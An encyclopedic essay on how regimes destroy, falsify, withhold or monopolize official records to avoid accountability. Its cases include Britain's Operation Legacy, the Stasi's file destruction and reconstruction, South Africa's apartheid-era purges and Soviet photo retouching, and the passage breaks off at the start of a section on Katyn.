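# Destruction, falsification and monopolization of records as a step toward permanent rule

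## Records and what depends on them

Governments record arrests, payments, births, land sales and prison transfers. People can later use those records to establish who gave an order, who owned a house or where a prisoner went. A ruler who controls the records therefore has some control over what anyone can prove against him. This matters for entrenchment, in which a ruler or regime becomes progressively harder to remove, and for accountability, meaning trials, dismissals, restitution and public truth-telling about abuses by officials. Most forms of accountability have to wait until the ruler has gone.

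### Terms

A record is a document, image or data entry that someone makes in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it, such as a midwife's note of a delivery. An archive is a body of records kept together, or the institution that keeps them. A hospital's old maternity files form an archive. A registry is an official list on which legal status depends, such as the civil register of births. A child missing from that register may have trouble getting a passport. Official statistics are figures that a government collects and publishes about the economy, population, health or courts, including the yearly number of births.

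The remaining terms concern trust in records. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a record. The ward's stamp and the file number on the midwife's note show which office produced it and where it has been since. Chain of custody is the log of everyone who held a piece of evidence, which shows that nobody altered it. If the note goes to court in a malpractice case, the signatures of the clerk, the courier and the lawyer who held it make up the chain. An independent copy is held where the ruler can neither reach it nor order its holder to alter it, such as a photograph of the birth certificate on the phone of a cousin abroad.

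Archivists apply provenance to whole bodies of records as well as single documents. They keep each office's records together and, where they can, in their original order, because the order is evidence. The United Nations' *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2015), a guide to archives for countries emerging from war or repression, gives the example of a police card index whose cards refer to documents filed by number. As long as the documents stay in order, a researcher can use the index to get from a name to a document, and a gap in the numbers is a sign that someone has removed a document.

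### Four operations on records

A ruler can keep records from serving other people by destroying them, falsifying them, withholding them, or making the state their only source.

Destroying records removes their content, and destroying a whole series of files also removes the context that made the surviving papers intelligible. Recovery then depends on duplicates and substitutes, and bureaucracies produce many of both. A report exists in at least two copies, the sender's and the recipient's, and according to the United Nations guide, some mid-level offices also send their reports to all their subordinate offices. OHCHR's *Report of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2011), the UN human rights office's account of an expert seminar on archives, mentions military hospital documents and pension fund records as substitutes for security files that prosecutors cannot get. Memoria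 Abierta, an Argentine human rights organization, has used blueprints and witness statements to show that buildings since demolished once held secret detention centres.

Falsification leaves a record in place with the wrong content. The true version is lost, and readers have less reason to trust the untouched records around it. Anyone who holds the original or an independent copy can find and correct the changes by comparison, but without one the falsification may never be discovered. Experts at the OHCHR seminar distinguished a document's authenticity from its veracity. A secret-police file can be authentic, in that the police wrote it, and still be full of lies. Provenance and chain of custody help expose later tampering, but an investigator needs other sources to detect an account that was false when the officer wrote it.

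Withholding a record leaves it intact, and the main loss is time, because witnesses and suspects die and deadlines for prosecution may run out. Opening the archive restores the full content unless someone has destroyed it in the meantime, but outsiders often cannot tell whether an archive is hidden or destroyed. OpenGlobalRights' *Archives and the fight against impunity* recounts that in the late 1990s Guatemala's government claimed that files on the killings of the 1980s had been stolen, lost or destroyed. In 2005, after the country's truth commission had finished its work, around 75 million pages of police documents turned up in a warehouse in Guatemala City.

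A state monopolizes records by stopping others from collecting information, or by taking what they have collected, until its own version has no competitor. In December 2008, for example, security forces in St Petersburg seized the archive of Memorial, a private human rights organization, including its hard drives and 20 years of material on Soviet repression. Seized material can in principle be returned, but nobody can recover observations that the state prevented people from making. Monopoly also makes the other three operations safer for the ruler, because most of the remedies described above depend on a source outside his control. However, it leaves him with fewer ways to check what his own officials tell him.

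### Records that describe and records that create

The damage also depends on the kind of record. Some records describe a fact that exists without them. If a guard burns a prison log, the detentions it recorded still happened, and cellmates can still testify to them. Other records create a legal status. A foreigner becomes a citizen through an official act of naturalization, and in many land registration systems a buyer becomes the owner only when the registrar enters the new name. Deleting such an entry can take away the right itself, or at least any practical way to use it, and forging one can give the right to someone else.

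Many records both describe a fact and affect how officials treat a person. An entry in a birth register describes a birth, but officials may treat a person without one as having no proven age or parentage. A record's function can also change. Chile's truth commission compiled a list of victims as part of its description of past crimes. OHCHR reports that the country's reparations law made everyone on that list eligible for payment, with no separate procedure for proving the claim from archives.

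### Which steps of a reversal need evidence

When a regime falls or relaxes its control, its successors may try to undo what it did. OHCHR lists prosecutions, institutional reform, truth-seeking and reparations as the usual approaches and says they all rely on archives. Some of these approaches need better evidence than others.

Criminal trials place the greatest demands on records, because a prosecutor has to connect a named defendant with a particular crime. Senior officials rarely commit crimes personally, so the case against them tends to rest on orders and reports. In one Guatemalan case of enforced disappearance, the prosecutor used more than 600 documents from the police archive. Courts may also refuse documents whose chain of custody has been broken, so a surviving file can still be useless at trial.

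Screening officials needs less proof, because the purpose is preventive and the heaviest sanction is normally dismissal. But it also risks injustice, because lustration, the screening of officials for past collaboration with a former regime's security services, relies on files that those services wrote. German law on the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, lets former agents and informers see their own files so that they can respond. According to the OHCHR report, this access is especially important because some people may have collaborated under torture or coercion.

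Returning seized property requires proof of who owned it before, and land registries are the obvious place to find it. People whom a regime has stripped of citizenship will usually need proof of birth, parentage or residence to regain it, which municipal registers tend to hold. In Latvia, information in the national archives was used to restore the names and personal details of many people. Some families in Guatemala need the archives to prove that a disappeared relative existed at all.

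Searches for missing people can succeed even with incomplete records. Investigators in Argentina used a partial set of the Buenos Aires police's fingerprint files to help identify bodies and verify that the dead had been victims of death squads. Argentine human rights groups had also kept the habeas corpus petitions of the dictatorship years, in which families asked a court to make the state produce a detained relative, and the letters families received in reply.

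Of the steps that depend on records, agreeing on what happened can probably best withstand their loss, because it can rest on many consistent accounts. Argentina's truth commission reported that its work was hampered because records on the disappeared had been destroyed or removed before the military handed over power. It relied instead on relatives, survivors and some participants in the repression, according to passages reproduced in *Determining the fate of missing persons* (2018), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Such agreement can also break down later. In *The Justice Archive*, Rangelov and Teitel describe significant revisionism in several regions three or four decades after dictatorship or war ended, and activists who resist it by combining trial and truth commission records with their own testimony.

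Destroying a set of files can end the case against a commander but leave enough evidence for a historian, or for a family looking for a grave.

### The international standard

The French jurist Louis Joinet, writing for a UN sub-commission on human rights, produced the standard that UN bodies cite on this subject. Joinet (1997), in *Question of the impunity of perpetrators of human rights violations*, proposed 42 principles. He defined impunity as the impossibility, in law or in fact, of bringing perpetrators to account. The first group of principles concerns the right to know, which belongs both to victims and their families and to peoples as a whole. He derived the state's "duty to remember" from the collective right.

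Principle 13 calls for technical measures and penalties against any "removal, destruction, concealment or falsification of archives", especially where the purpose is impunity. That wording covers three of the four operations but does not mention monopolizing. Under other principles, victims have access to archives, people named in a file can add a reply to it, and new authorities should start with an inventory, paying special attention to places of detention. Joinet also ruled that intelligence files should not incriminate anyone except top officials and established staff of the services unless several other reliable sources confirm them.

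Diane Orentlicher, a law professor whom the UN appointed as an independent expert, revised the text eight years later. Orentlicher (2005), in *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights*, kept the rule against destroying archives almost unchanged and dropped the one on corroborating intelligence files. The larger change concerns secrecy. Under the 1997 text a government could never cite national security to keep courts or commissions of inquiry out of an archive. The updated text allows a refusal in exceptional circumstances, on three conditions:

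- the law provides for the restriction;
- the government has demonstrated that it is necessary in a democratic society to protect a legitimate national security interest;
- an independent court can review the refusal.

Orentlicher's commentary in *Report of the independent expert to update the Set of Principles* (2005) removes some of the extra room this appears to give governments. She wrote that an interest is not legitimate if the actual purpose or effect of the restriction is to spare a government embarrassment or to prevent exposure of wrongdoing. She also came close to addressing monopoly, writing that states must respect and protect the right of private organizations and individuals to collect, preserve and make available documents on abuses. She recommended storing copies of archives in diverse locations where possible.

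Neither version binds any state. Joinet described his principles as guidance and "not legal standards in the strict sense", and Orentlicher repeated the point. In its resolution *Impunity* (1998), the UN Commission on Human Rights only noted the principles and asked for comments on them, so OpenGlobalRights overstates what happened when it says the UN adopted them that year.

The law is firmer on a narrower right. The international convention against enforced disappearance, in force since December 2010, gives victims, defined to include anyone directly harmed, the right to know the truth about the circumstances of a disappearance and the fate of the person. For the Americas, Rangelov and Teitel trace a "right to truth" through the case law of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and think it appears to imply a right to the preservation of records. OHCHR goes further, holding that the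 right to the truth has grown from cases of missing people to cover torture and extrajudicial executions, and that the state's duty to protect such records extends to those in private hands.

### Telling deliberate destruction from other losses

A missing file proves little by itself, because no organization can save every record it creates and most records lose their value once their administrative, financial or legal purpose has ended. The United Nations guide contrasts a contract for cleaning services, which an office may throw away, with a police surveillance file, which it should keep permanently. Still, the rules in the UN documents provide most of what an investigator needs to determine why a file is missing.

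Routine disposal follows a written rule. The rule should predate any dispute over the records, state how long to keep each type of record and what to do with it afterwards, and apply to every record of that type. An office that has followed such a rule can normally produce it, ideally with a list of what it destroyed and when.

Signs of neglect appear in an archive's building and budget. By the spring of 2008, the national archives of Sierra Leone had no assured electricity, no control of temperature or humidity, and inadequate security. Timor-Leste's truth commission lost some of its databases to power failures. Damp and power cuts damage harmless and incriminating files alike, so they don't explain a loss confined to incriminating files. The distinction between neglect and deliberate destruction is not always clear, however, because a government can let an inconvenient archive rot by refusing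 to fund it.

A record that is lawfully kept secret still exists, and its holder can be required to prove this to someone independent. The three conditions in the updated principles work as a check, and so does an end date for the secrecy; experts at the OHCHR seminar cited a European recommendation of 30 years at most. If an agency will not let even a court-appointed expert list what it holds, outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping records secret or has destroyed them.

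The best evidence of deliberate destruction is an order. *Determining the fate of missing persons* reports that Stasi employees followed official destruction orders in 1989 and 1990. Where no order survives, the strongest signs are losses that fall mainly on the security services' records and that cluster around an election, an inquiry or a change of government. Departures from the office's own disposal rules are also evidence, as are index cards for documents that are missing. A careful official can defeat some of these checks, for example by rewriting the disposal rules first. This is one reason the United Nations guide advises incoming authorities to briefly halt all destruction of government records, with criminal penalties, while a trusted person, ideally the national archivist, reviews the existing instructions. Officials can hardly claim that destroying files during such a halt was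 routine.

Proof that records were destroyed deliberately does not show why it was done. In 1989, fifteen years after its dictatorship ended, Greece destroyed some 16 million files on the political activities of its citizens. It did so openly, under a new law, reasoning that the state should not keep such references to people it had since vindicated. The authorities had already used the files to compensate victims and to purge those responsible for the repression, so impunity was apparently not the aim. The Spanish archivist Antonio González Quintana, quoted in *Determining the fate of missing persons*, nonetheless judged that the decision had left Greece with no written history of the repression and had prevented possible new forms of compensation.

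## Destroying files before power changes hands

Written orders to destroy files survive from British colonies before independence, from East Germany in 1989 and from South Africa in the early 1990s. In each place officials expected to lose control of their archives, but British administrators had years to prepare and the Stasi had weeks. Most were trying to limit what their successors could learn and had little hope of staying in office.

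### Operation Legacy

In 1961 Iain Macleod, Britain's colonial secretary, instructed officials across the empire to remove from their files, before independence, whatever the new governments should not see. That included anything that might embarrass the British government or that readers could take as evidence of racial prejudice or religious bias. *Britain's dirty colonial laundry goes public* (2013), a No Right Turn blog post reproducing press coverage, also lists material that "might embarrass members of the police, military forces, public servants". The programme was called Operation Legacy in several colonies.

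Officials sorted the files into "legacy" files, which would pass to the new government, and "watch" files, which they would burn or secretly send to Britain. Only British subjects of European descent were allowed to do this work, which kept local clerks from seeing which files were removed. The new government was not supposed to learn that watch files had ever existed, so when officials removed one from a numbered series, they put a dummy in its place to hide the gap.

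According to Imperial & Global Forum's *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire’s Past* (2025), the Colonial Office tacitly encouraged staff in Guiana and Malta to remove particular papers from folders, and staff in North Borneo checked correspondence for content to take out. This comes close to falsification, because a reader who opens such a folder has no reason to think anything is missing.

Officials who burned files had to break up the ash so that nobody could reconstruct a page. Boing Boing's *Evidence of Britain's colonial crimes revealed* (2012) reprints an instruction that also allowed officials in Kenya to sink files in weighted crates in "very deep and current-free water". In British Guiana two secretaries burned files in an oil drum in the grounds of Government House until the army agreed to help. In Malaya officials drove five lorry loads of files to a naval base in a single run.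 London later warned other colonies not to copy this because it had been too visible. After each batch the responsible officer sent London a signed certificate of destruction.

### The files at Hanslope Park

*'Operation Legacy'* (Sato, 2017) describes the programme as the destruction and concealment of colonial records worldwide. The watch files that officials shipped home ended up at Hanslope Park, a Foreign Office site in England. They came to light because Kenyan survivors of detention camps from the Mau Mau uprising, a 1950s revolt against British rule, sued the British government over torture. The Foreign Office argued that any liability had passed to Kenya at independence in 1963, but the High Court rejected the argument. The historians David Anderson and Caroline Elkins had maintained for years that Britain had removed records from Kenya, and during the litigation the Foreign Office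 admitted that it held them.

In June 2011 the foreign secretary appointed Tony Badger, a Cambridge historian, to oversee the release. By 2013 the public could read all but a very small percentage of the files, according to the British government's page *Colonial administration files*. The National Archives holds them as series FCO 141, which contains some 20,000 files from around 40 territories. Also in 2013, the government agreed to pay £19.9 million to more than 5,000 Kenyan claimants. It expressed regret but denied legal liability.

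The final release also included papers from the Foreign Office's records branch on how it had managed the files, "including some destruction of records", according to WiredGov's *Eighth tranche of colonial administration records to be released* (2013). One item in the series, catalogued as The National Archives' *Migrated records*, concerns the disposal of classified material and contains papers from 1995 to 2012. This suggests someone in the department was dealing with the subject long before the admission in court.

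The release did not bring back the records that officials had burned. A surviving document from British Guiana, published by Carleton University, suggests that officials could destroy certain records because England had copies, but no such copies have appeared among the released files. The government that ordered the destruction would also have held any copies in London, so they would not have been independent.

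### The Stasi in 1989 and 1990

On 6 November 1989, as demonstrations came closer to the Stasi's district offices, the minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered those offices to reduce their files. According to the archive's commentary in Stasi Mediathek's *Weisung des Ministers zur Aktenreduzierung in den Kreis- und Objektdienststellen*, staff were to destroy most of their service regulations on the spot, and to move files on informers and victims to regional headquarters if the danger required it. Many offices confused the two tasks and destroyed personal files as well. The work on the files largely paralysed the district offices, which ran about half of the Stasi's informers. Such disruption seriously weakens a regime that still hopes to survive, because it loses the means of watching its opponents when it most needs them.

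Stasi staff burned, pulped and shredded paper until the shredders broke down under the load, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Puzzlers’ reassemble shredded Stasi files, bit by bit*. They then tore files by hand. WGBH's *Piecing Together the World's Largest Jigsaw Puzzle* (2012) describes the destruction as continuing day and night for about three months.

Rumours of the destruction spread, and a Stasi officer confirmed them in a radio interview. On 4 and 5 December citizens occupied regional and district offices across the country. They demanded that staff stop the destruction and seal the archives, and they wanted to inspect furnaces, ash bins, car boots and briefcases. On 7 December the prime minister, Hans Modrow, and the state secretary Walter Halbritter sent a telex allowing the destruction to resume under supervision. According to Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben von Modrow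 und Staatsekretär Halbritter an die Beauftragten des Ministerrates*, they reasoned that the Stasi had had no right to collect the information. Greece used a similar justification that year, but only after using its files to compensate victims. Modrow's government withdrew the telex the next day.

The occupations did not save all the files. In the first half of 1990, the interim government and the Round Table, where it negotiated with the opposition, approved the destruction of more records, including those of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service. According to *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*, published by the German Federal Archives, which now hold the files, this approval was given under pressure and against some resistance.

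Nobody has established how much of its archive the Stasi destroyed. South China Morning Post's *That's torn it* cites estimates by some researchers of 10 to 40 per cent. According to Bundesarchiv (2025), the surviving written material fills about 112,500 metres of shelving and includes 47.8 million index cards.

### Reassembling the torn pages

Officers who tore files by hand put the pieces in bags to be burned or pulped later, but about 16,000 bags survived. The Federal Archives estimate that these bags still hold 40 to 55 million pages in 400 to 600 million pieces. A few thousand other bags contained machine-shredded paper, which nobody can reassemble, and the archive disposed of them in 1991 after an inspection.

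Workers began piecing pages together by hand in 1995. They spread out the contents of a bag, match the fragments and glue them together. Archivists then index the restored pages. Manual reconstruction works mainly for pages torn into halves or quarters. One bag takes a worker about 18 months on average, according to The Local.

According to the German government's report to parliament, *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026), by January 2026 workers had wholly or partly restored about 1.74 million sheets from some 600 bags by hand. A computer project had restored about 91,000 pages from 23 bags. Together, that is roughly 4 per cent of the bags in three decades. At the same pace, restoring the rest by hand would take nearly 800 years.

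The computer project began in 2007 at a Fraunhofer research institute and has cost about 6.5 million euros so far. Its software matched scanned fragments, and by 2013 its developers could show that it worked in principle. But it never reached the target of reassembling 80 per cent of the material automatically, so people would have had to do too much of the matching themselves. The scanners could not handle the quantity either. Scanning stopped in 2014 and reassembly in 2016, and the government cancelled the contract in January 2023.

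Later that year the Federal Archives invited companies and universities to propose a new method. None had a product already in use for a comparable task, though some had technology they could develop further. According to the government report, a full solution might cost tens to hundreds of millions of euros. The archives proposed a three-million-euro pilot to find out, but in June 2026 there was no money for it. Better matching software alone would not be enough, because hundreds of millions of scraps still have to be scanned.

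The restored pages nonetheless include useful files on the persecution of the dissidents Robert Havemann and Jürgen Fuchs, and on doping in East German sport.

### South Africa from 1978 to 1996

South African officials destroyed files over a longer period and had legal opinions to protect them. The main account is *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter in the report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid. The Archives Act of 1962 required offices to get permission from the archival authorities before destroying state records. But in 1978 the prime minister signed guidelines that let department heads destroy classified papers without that permission. The State Archives Service did not learn of these guidelines until 1991.

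The act exempted documents that "from their nature" required other treatment. In 1991 it emerged that the National Intelligence Service had destroyed a recording of a 1989 meeting between Nelson Mandela and President P. W. Botha. The archivists objected. That December, a state legal opinion held that the exemption covered sensitive documents, so an office could destroy any record it considered sensitive without asking anyone.

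Routine disposal then turned into a purge. In March 1992 the head office of the Security Branch, the political police, ordered the destruction of all operational records on paper, microfilm and computer, and of any documentation about them. The order apparently reached local offices by word of mouth. On 2 June 1993 the cabinet approved guidelines that extended the practice to every department. A circular in July advised departments to destroy classified documents they had received from elsewhere. Records usually survive a purge through such duplicates. Intelligence headquarters alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm over six to eight months in 1993, partly in a steelworks furnace in Pretoria.

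Brian Currin, the director of Lawyers for Human Rights, challenged the July circular in court. On 27 September 1993 the government agreed to stop treating records as exempt merely because they were classified. By 2 November it had a new legal opinion that revived the exemption for sensitive records, and the intelligence service went on destroying files until late 1994, months after the country's first democratic election. In November 1996 the successor agency was still destroying records inherited from the intelligence services of the former black homelands, in defiance of two official halts.

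### What limits destruction

Modern bureaucracies produce more paper than they can discreetly destroy. The South African police had to use plants owned by private companies, including the paper manufacturers Nampak and Sappi, and each outside plant adds witnesses. A government can reduce this problem by starting early, as Britain did. Staff with only a few weeks' notice tend to destroy whatever is nearest, and the Stasi's officers destroyed everyday office records along with the incriminating ones.

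The July 1993 circular was meant to deal with copies, but it only partly worked. Investigators found eleven backup tapes of the Security Branch's head office database, and at least seven were readable. The army's papers on the National Security Management System, the network through which the government coordinated repression in the 1980s, mostly disappeared. But 54 boxes survived in the Eastern Cape because they were needed for an inquest into the death of the activist Matthew Goniwe. The Stasi had microfilmed some files before destroying the originals, and the films are still in the archive.

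Staff can also refuse to destroy records, delay doing so, or leak the orders. Eleven Security Branch offices kept some of the operational records that head office had ordered them to destroy, though the commission does not say whether this was resistance or inertia. The Justice Department ignored both the June guidelines and the July circular. The files of its Security Legislation Directorate, which advised ministers on whom to ban, survive in excellent condition back to 1949. According to the commission, the circular became public because a State Archives Service employee reportedly leaked it to the press, and then to Currin, after the director had failed to act. Some officials kept documents for selfish reasons. Members of a covert military unit, the Civil Co-operation Bureau, took papers home as "insurance policies". In 1997 investigators recovered trunks of documents on the chemical and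 biological weapons programme, which its former head had stored with a colleague.

Physical control of the building seems to have mattered more than legal protection. The crowds in East Germany interrupted the destruction within days, whereas Currin's settlement had almost no effect. He later said that enforcing it would have required tying the government's hands and confiscating its machinery for destroying documents. The African National Congress, the main liberation movement, had called for a halt to the destruction as early as March 1992 but did not make this a condition in the negotiations. Doing so was probably its best chance to stop the purge, although the commission accepts that the purge might have gone ahead anyway.

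An orderly purge also creates records, because local staff write certificates and lists to prove to head office that they have obeyed. Three Security Branch offices kept lists of the files they had sent away for destruction, even though the order also covered such lists. The lists cannot replace the files, but investigators can use them to learn which files existed and who was under surveillance. South African intelligence officers seldom completed the certificates that their own rules required. This hid the extent of the loss, but it also left their superiors unable to tell which files staff had burned and which they had taken home.

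### How selective destruction biases what survives

When officials choose which files to destroy, they change what the remaining files appear to prove. Suppose an office holds 200 files, half of which record an abuse. If staff destroy 90 of those 100 files and only 10 of the others, a later researcher will find abuses in 10 of the 100 surviving files and may conclude that abuses were rare.

The South African intelligence service's norms classed any information that could show it had violated people's rights as sensitive, but the cabinet guidelines told departments to take special care not to destroy documents that could refute untrue allegations. Staff who followed both would destroy evidence against the government while keeping evidence in its favour.

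The commission's findings fit this pattern. The prison files of Mandela and other political prisoners were intact, but the commission could find no body of records from the Civil Co-operation Bureau. Nearly all the general files left at Security Branch head office dated from after 1990, so they cover little of the period of harshest repression. To describe one intelligence project in the KwaZulu homeland, the commission had to rely entirely on testimony from the project's former operatives.

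Under Operation Legacy, officials removed material that embarrassed Britain from the files they left in the former colonies, and shipped to Hanslope Park papers they had singled out as sensitive. A historian who used only the files left behind would get too favourable a picture of colonial rule. The Hanslope files correct this only partly, since officials may well have burned the worst papers in the colonies. History Workshop's *Empire & Decolonisation* calls the result "a highly curated vision of empire’s end".

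Reconstruction introduces a bias too. The archives in Germany give priority to units that persecuted people and units with few intact records, and workers start with pages torn into large pieces. These choices are sensible, but if officers tore their most damaging papers into the smallest pieces, workers will get to those papers last.

Outside sources can reveal some of these distortions, but the South African police had seized many of those sources. The Security Branch apparently destroyed everything it had confiscated from individuals and organizations opposed to apartheid. The commission thought this material had arguably been the country's richest collection on the struggle.

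## Retouched photographs and rewritten history in the Soviet Union

After the secret police arrested a prominent official, Soviet editors under Joseph Stalin, dictator from 1929 to 1953, removed his face from photographs and his name from books. Burned files leave gaps that an investigator can learn from, but these editors usually filled the gaps, so readers of later editions had no sign that the official had ever been there. Most of the known examples come from David King, a British designer who spent four decades collecting originals and altered versions. He published many of them side by side in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997).

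### How editors removed a person

People were normally removed from photographs after they were arrested or fell from favour. No single ministry ran this work. According to King, quoted in *How Photos Became a Weapon in Stalin's Great Purge* (Blakemore, 2018), "a word in an editor's ear" or a discreet telephone call from above was enough to end all mention of a person. Spoken orders leave little evidence, so historians mostly have to date a removal from the published editions.

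A retoucher then cut the figure out with a scalpel or painted over it with an airbrush, and had to invent whatever the body had hidden. In a review of King's book for the Hoover Institution, the historian Robert Conquest describes how retouchers filled the gaps. The one who removed Abel Yenukidze, a purged official, from a group portrait made up the suit of a man standing behind him. Lev Kamenev, one of the leaders of the 1917 revolution, was replaced with a bush. Sometimes retouchers moved the remaining figures together instead.

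The authorities also censored books already in circulation. After Stalin expelled his rival Leon Trotsky in 1929, they banned Trotsky's works from state libraries and museums, as King recalled in an essay for a 2013 exhibition at Moscow's Gulag museum. The Maclean's article *Now you see him* describes a hunt for copies of *Ten Years of Uzbekistan*, a 1934 album of local leaders, many of whom Stalin later purged. Black ink covered their portraits. A new edition with the altered picture came last and might appear years after the arrest.

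### The Leningrad photograph and Yezhov

One photograph of Stalin with party officials at a regional conference in Leningrad went through several such editions. Intellectual Takeout dates it to 1924 or 1925, but the caption that Blakemore credits to the Tate Archive, which holds King's collection, gives 1926, as does The Met's catalogue entry for an original print, *Nikolai Antipov, Stalin, Sergei Kirov, Nikolai Shvernik, and Nicolay Komarov*. Most accounts of the picture leave out Komarov. His name is also missing from the title of a 1936 version, The Met's *Nikolai Antipov, Stalin, Sergei Kirov, and Nikolai Shvernik in Leningrad, 1926*, so an editor may simply have cropped him out.

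The Independent and the World Socialist Web Site's *Exposing Stalin's "retouching"* (1998) describe most of the later versions. Luminous-Lint's *Josef Stalin, Sergey Kirov, and Nikolay Shvenrik* catalogues a version from a textbook.

| Version | Men named or shown |
|---|---|
| Original print, 1926 | Antipov, Stalin, Kirov, Shvernik, Komarov |
| Album in memory of Kirov, 1936 | Antipov, Stalin, Kirov, Shvernik |
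| Pictorial history of the USSR, 1940 | Stalin, Kirov, Shvernik (a chandelier has also gone) |
| School history of the USSR, 1948 | Stalin, Kirov, Shvernik |
| Biography of Stalin, 1949 | Stalin, Kirov |
| Painting based on the photograph | Stalin |

Only Antipov disappeared from the photograph as he fell out of favour, although Blakemore writes that each man did. Kirov died in 1934 and the party honoured him afterwards. Shvernik chaired the state commission on Nazi crimes during the war and was still in the textbook in 1948. Editors probably removed Kirov and Shvernik to make Stalin more prominent.

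Nikolai Yezhov ran the secret police during the Great Purge of the later 1930s, in which an estimated 750,000 people died. In April 1937 a photographer took a picture of him walking beside the Moscow-Volga Canal with Stalin and two other leaders. Yezhov lost Stalin's favour in 1938, and the state executed him after a secret trial, in 1940 according to NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia*. A retoucher removed him from the photograph and only had to extend the canal to fill the space, because Yezhov had stood at the end of the row.

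Conquest contrasts Yezhov, who disappeared from public life and went unmentioned for decades, with Trotsky and Kamenev, whose revolutionary past was erased but who still appeared in the newspapers as supposed agents of Hitler. King adds that in the late 1930s the censors banned even hostile references to Trotsky.

Retouchers also had to keep pictures consistent with the official account of each person. Tate reproduces a 1925 photograph of ten men at a party conference. When the photograph reappeared in 1939, only four of them remained. One was Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who had died of a gunshot wound in 1937. The commissar for health and three doctors had signed a post-mortem that gave the cause as a heart attack, so in public he was still a loyal comrade and could stay in the picture.

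### Minutes, histories and encyclopedias

The party's official history, the *Short Course* of 1938, gave other authors a version to follow. It presented Stalin as Lenin's true ally and the leaders he had defeated as traitors. Original records were also altered. According to Conquest, someone later changed the minutes of a 1918 Politburo meeting to make Stalin's position on the peace treaty with Germany appear closer to Lenin's.

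Encyclopedias were harder to control because they took decades to complete, and subscribers already had the early volumes. The first volume of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, published in 1926, listed 14 editors on its title page. By 1938, according to Time, only the chief editor was left.

The best-known correction concerns Lavrenty Beria, Yezhov's successor. The new leaders arrested and executed him in 1953, after Stalin's death. The fifth volume of the encyclopedia's second edition, which went to press in 1950, contained an admiring biography of him. In late 1953 or early 1954 the publisher wrote to subscribers recommending that they remove pages 21 to 24 and a portrait, using "scissors or a razor blade". According to iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*, they were to leave a margin and paste the enclosed replacements onto it. The new pages filled the alphabetical gap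 with a greatly expanded article on the Bering Sea.

This method was clumsy because subscribers had to do the cutting themselves, and the letter drew their attention to the man they were supposed to forget. Time printed the instructions about a week after they arrived. Collectors now look for copies that still include Beria.

The practice continued after Stalin's death. After his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him in 1956, retouchers removed Stalin himself from some pictures. In 1964 the editors of a local party history expected Faizulla Khodzhayev, an executed Uzbek leader, to be rehabilitated but could not yet assume it, so they printed his photograph with a large false beard over most of his face. A 1967 book of Lenin photographs still left out Trotsky and Kamenev, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) reports that editors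 had cut all mention of the mass purges.

### Why people censored their own books

Ordinary people cut out or inked over faces in books they owned. Some families destroyed pictures of their arrested relatives. The artist Aleksandr Rodchenko, who had produced the Uzbek album, kept a copy in which the faces of executed officials were blacked out.

The Soviet state could not search every bookshelf, but a few visible punishments frightened owners into doing most of the censorship themselves. In the 1930s anyone caught with a picture of Trotsky could expect arrest, prison and probably execution, so owners had good reason to find such pictures before the police did. They also knew better than the police what was on their shelves. Editors received their orders privately, so readers had to guess who was forbidden, and it was safest to remove anyone who had been arrested.

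This weakened the protection that duplicates usually give against falsification. Duplicates saved many South African files because the people holding them were slow or unwilling to destroy them. In the Soviet Union, people were afraid to have them. A few took the risk anyway. The artist Sergei Pichugin pasted a drawing of Trotsky into the back of a picture frame, where it stayed hidden for more than fifty years. Even a defaced page is better evidence than a good retouching, because the black blot shows that someone was there.

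### Haste, poor skill or a warning

Some retouching is so rough that it is hard to miss. In a 1936 reproduction of a snapshot of Trotsky and his wife in a car, a crudely added figure covers them. The World Socialist Web Site, which belongs to a Trotskyist party, suggests that the people responsible wanted to intimidate viewers. This is possible, since an obvious alteration reminds people what happens to enemies, but the article cites no order or testimony showing that intent, and most of the other evidence is against it.

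Editors received their instructions quietly, and new editions appeared without announcement. Conquest considered the better fakes "minor masterpieces" for their time, and such careful work would have been pointless if the aim was for people to notice the removals. Clumsy retouching also predates Stalin's terror. In 1917 the makers of a revolutionary postcard crudely changed a jeweller's sign advertising watches to read "Struggle for your rights".

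The crude retouching seems more likely to have resulted from haste and uneven skill than from a deliberate attempt to frighten people. Many different publishers did the work, and they had to alter the same pictures repeatedly as the list of enemies grew. The surviving examples may also exaggerate how crude the retouching was, because frightened owners, not professional retouchers, blacked out many of the faces, and a skilful fake goes unnoticed unless someone has the original. The rough work may still have frightened people, whatever the reason for it.

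### How King found the originals

King went to Moscow in 1970 and asked for photographs of Trotsky. In the boxes for the letter T he found Tolstoy and Turgenev but no Trotsky, according to Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017), so he had to look abroad.

In the 1920s and 1930s the Communist International (Comintern), Moscow's organization of foreign communist parties, shipped enormous quantities of photographs, magazines and books to the West to advertise the new state. When Stalin later purged the people in them, the Comintern could not get the material back. By the 1970s few people wanted it, and King collected it from second-hand bookshops, news agencies and private owners. Tate reprints an anecdote in which a Zurich bookseller sent him to a dark cellar to look for photographs, then told him he was standing on them. Former comrades of Trotsky brought out envelopes they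 had not opened for decades, and Trotsky's grandson showed King rare pictures in Mexico. An untouched copy of the Uzbek album turned up in Berlin.

King could see exactly what a retoucher had changed by comparing one of these independent copies with a later Soviet version. Stamps and labels on the backs of the prints recorded some of their provenance. The method works best for people who appeared in exported material, so the original image of a local official whose picture never left his province may be impossible to recover. Comparison can also prove that someone was removed without explaining why. For example, a retoucher removed a bearded man from a photograph of a 1920 Cossack congress, but Maclean's could not report the man's name or offence.

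### Katyn

The Soviet government falsified an entire criminal investigation into the Katyn massacre. On 5 March 1940 the Politburo, the party's highest committee, approved Beria's proposal to shoot about 25,700 Polish prisoners without a hearing. The secret police, then called the NKVD, killed 21,857 people at several sites, including 4,421 in the Katyn Forest near Smolensk, according to a KGB count quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013).

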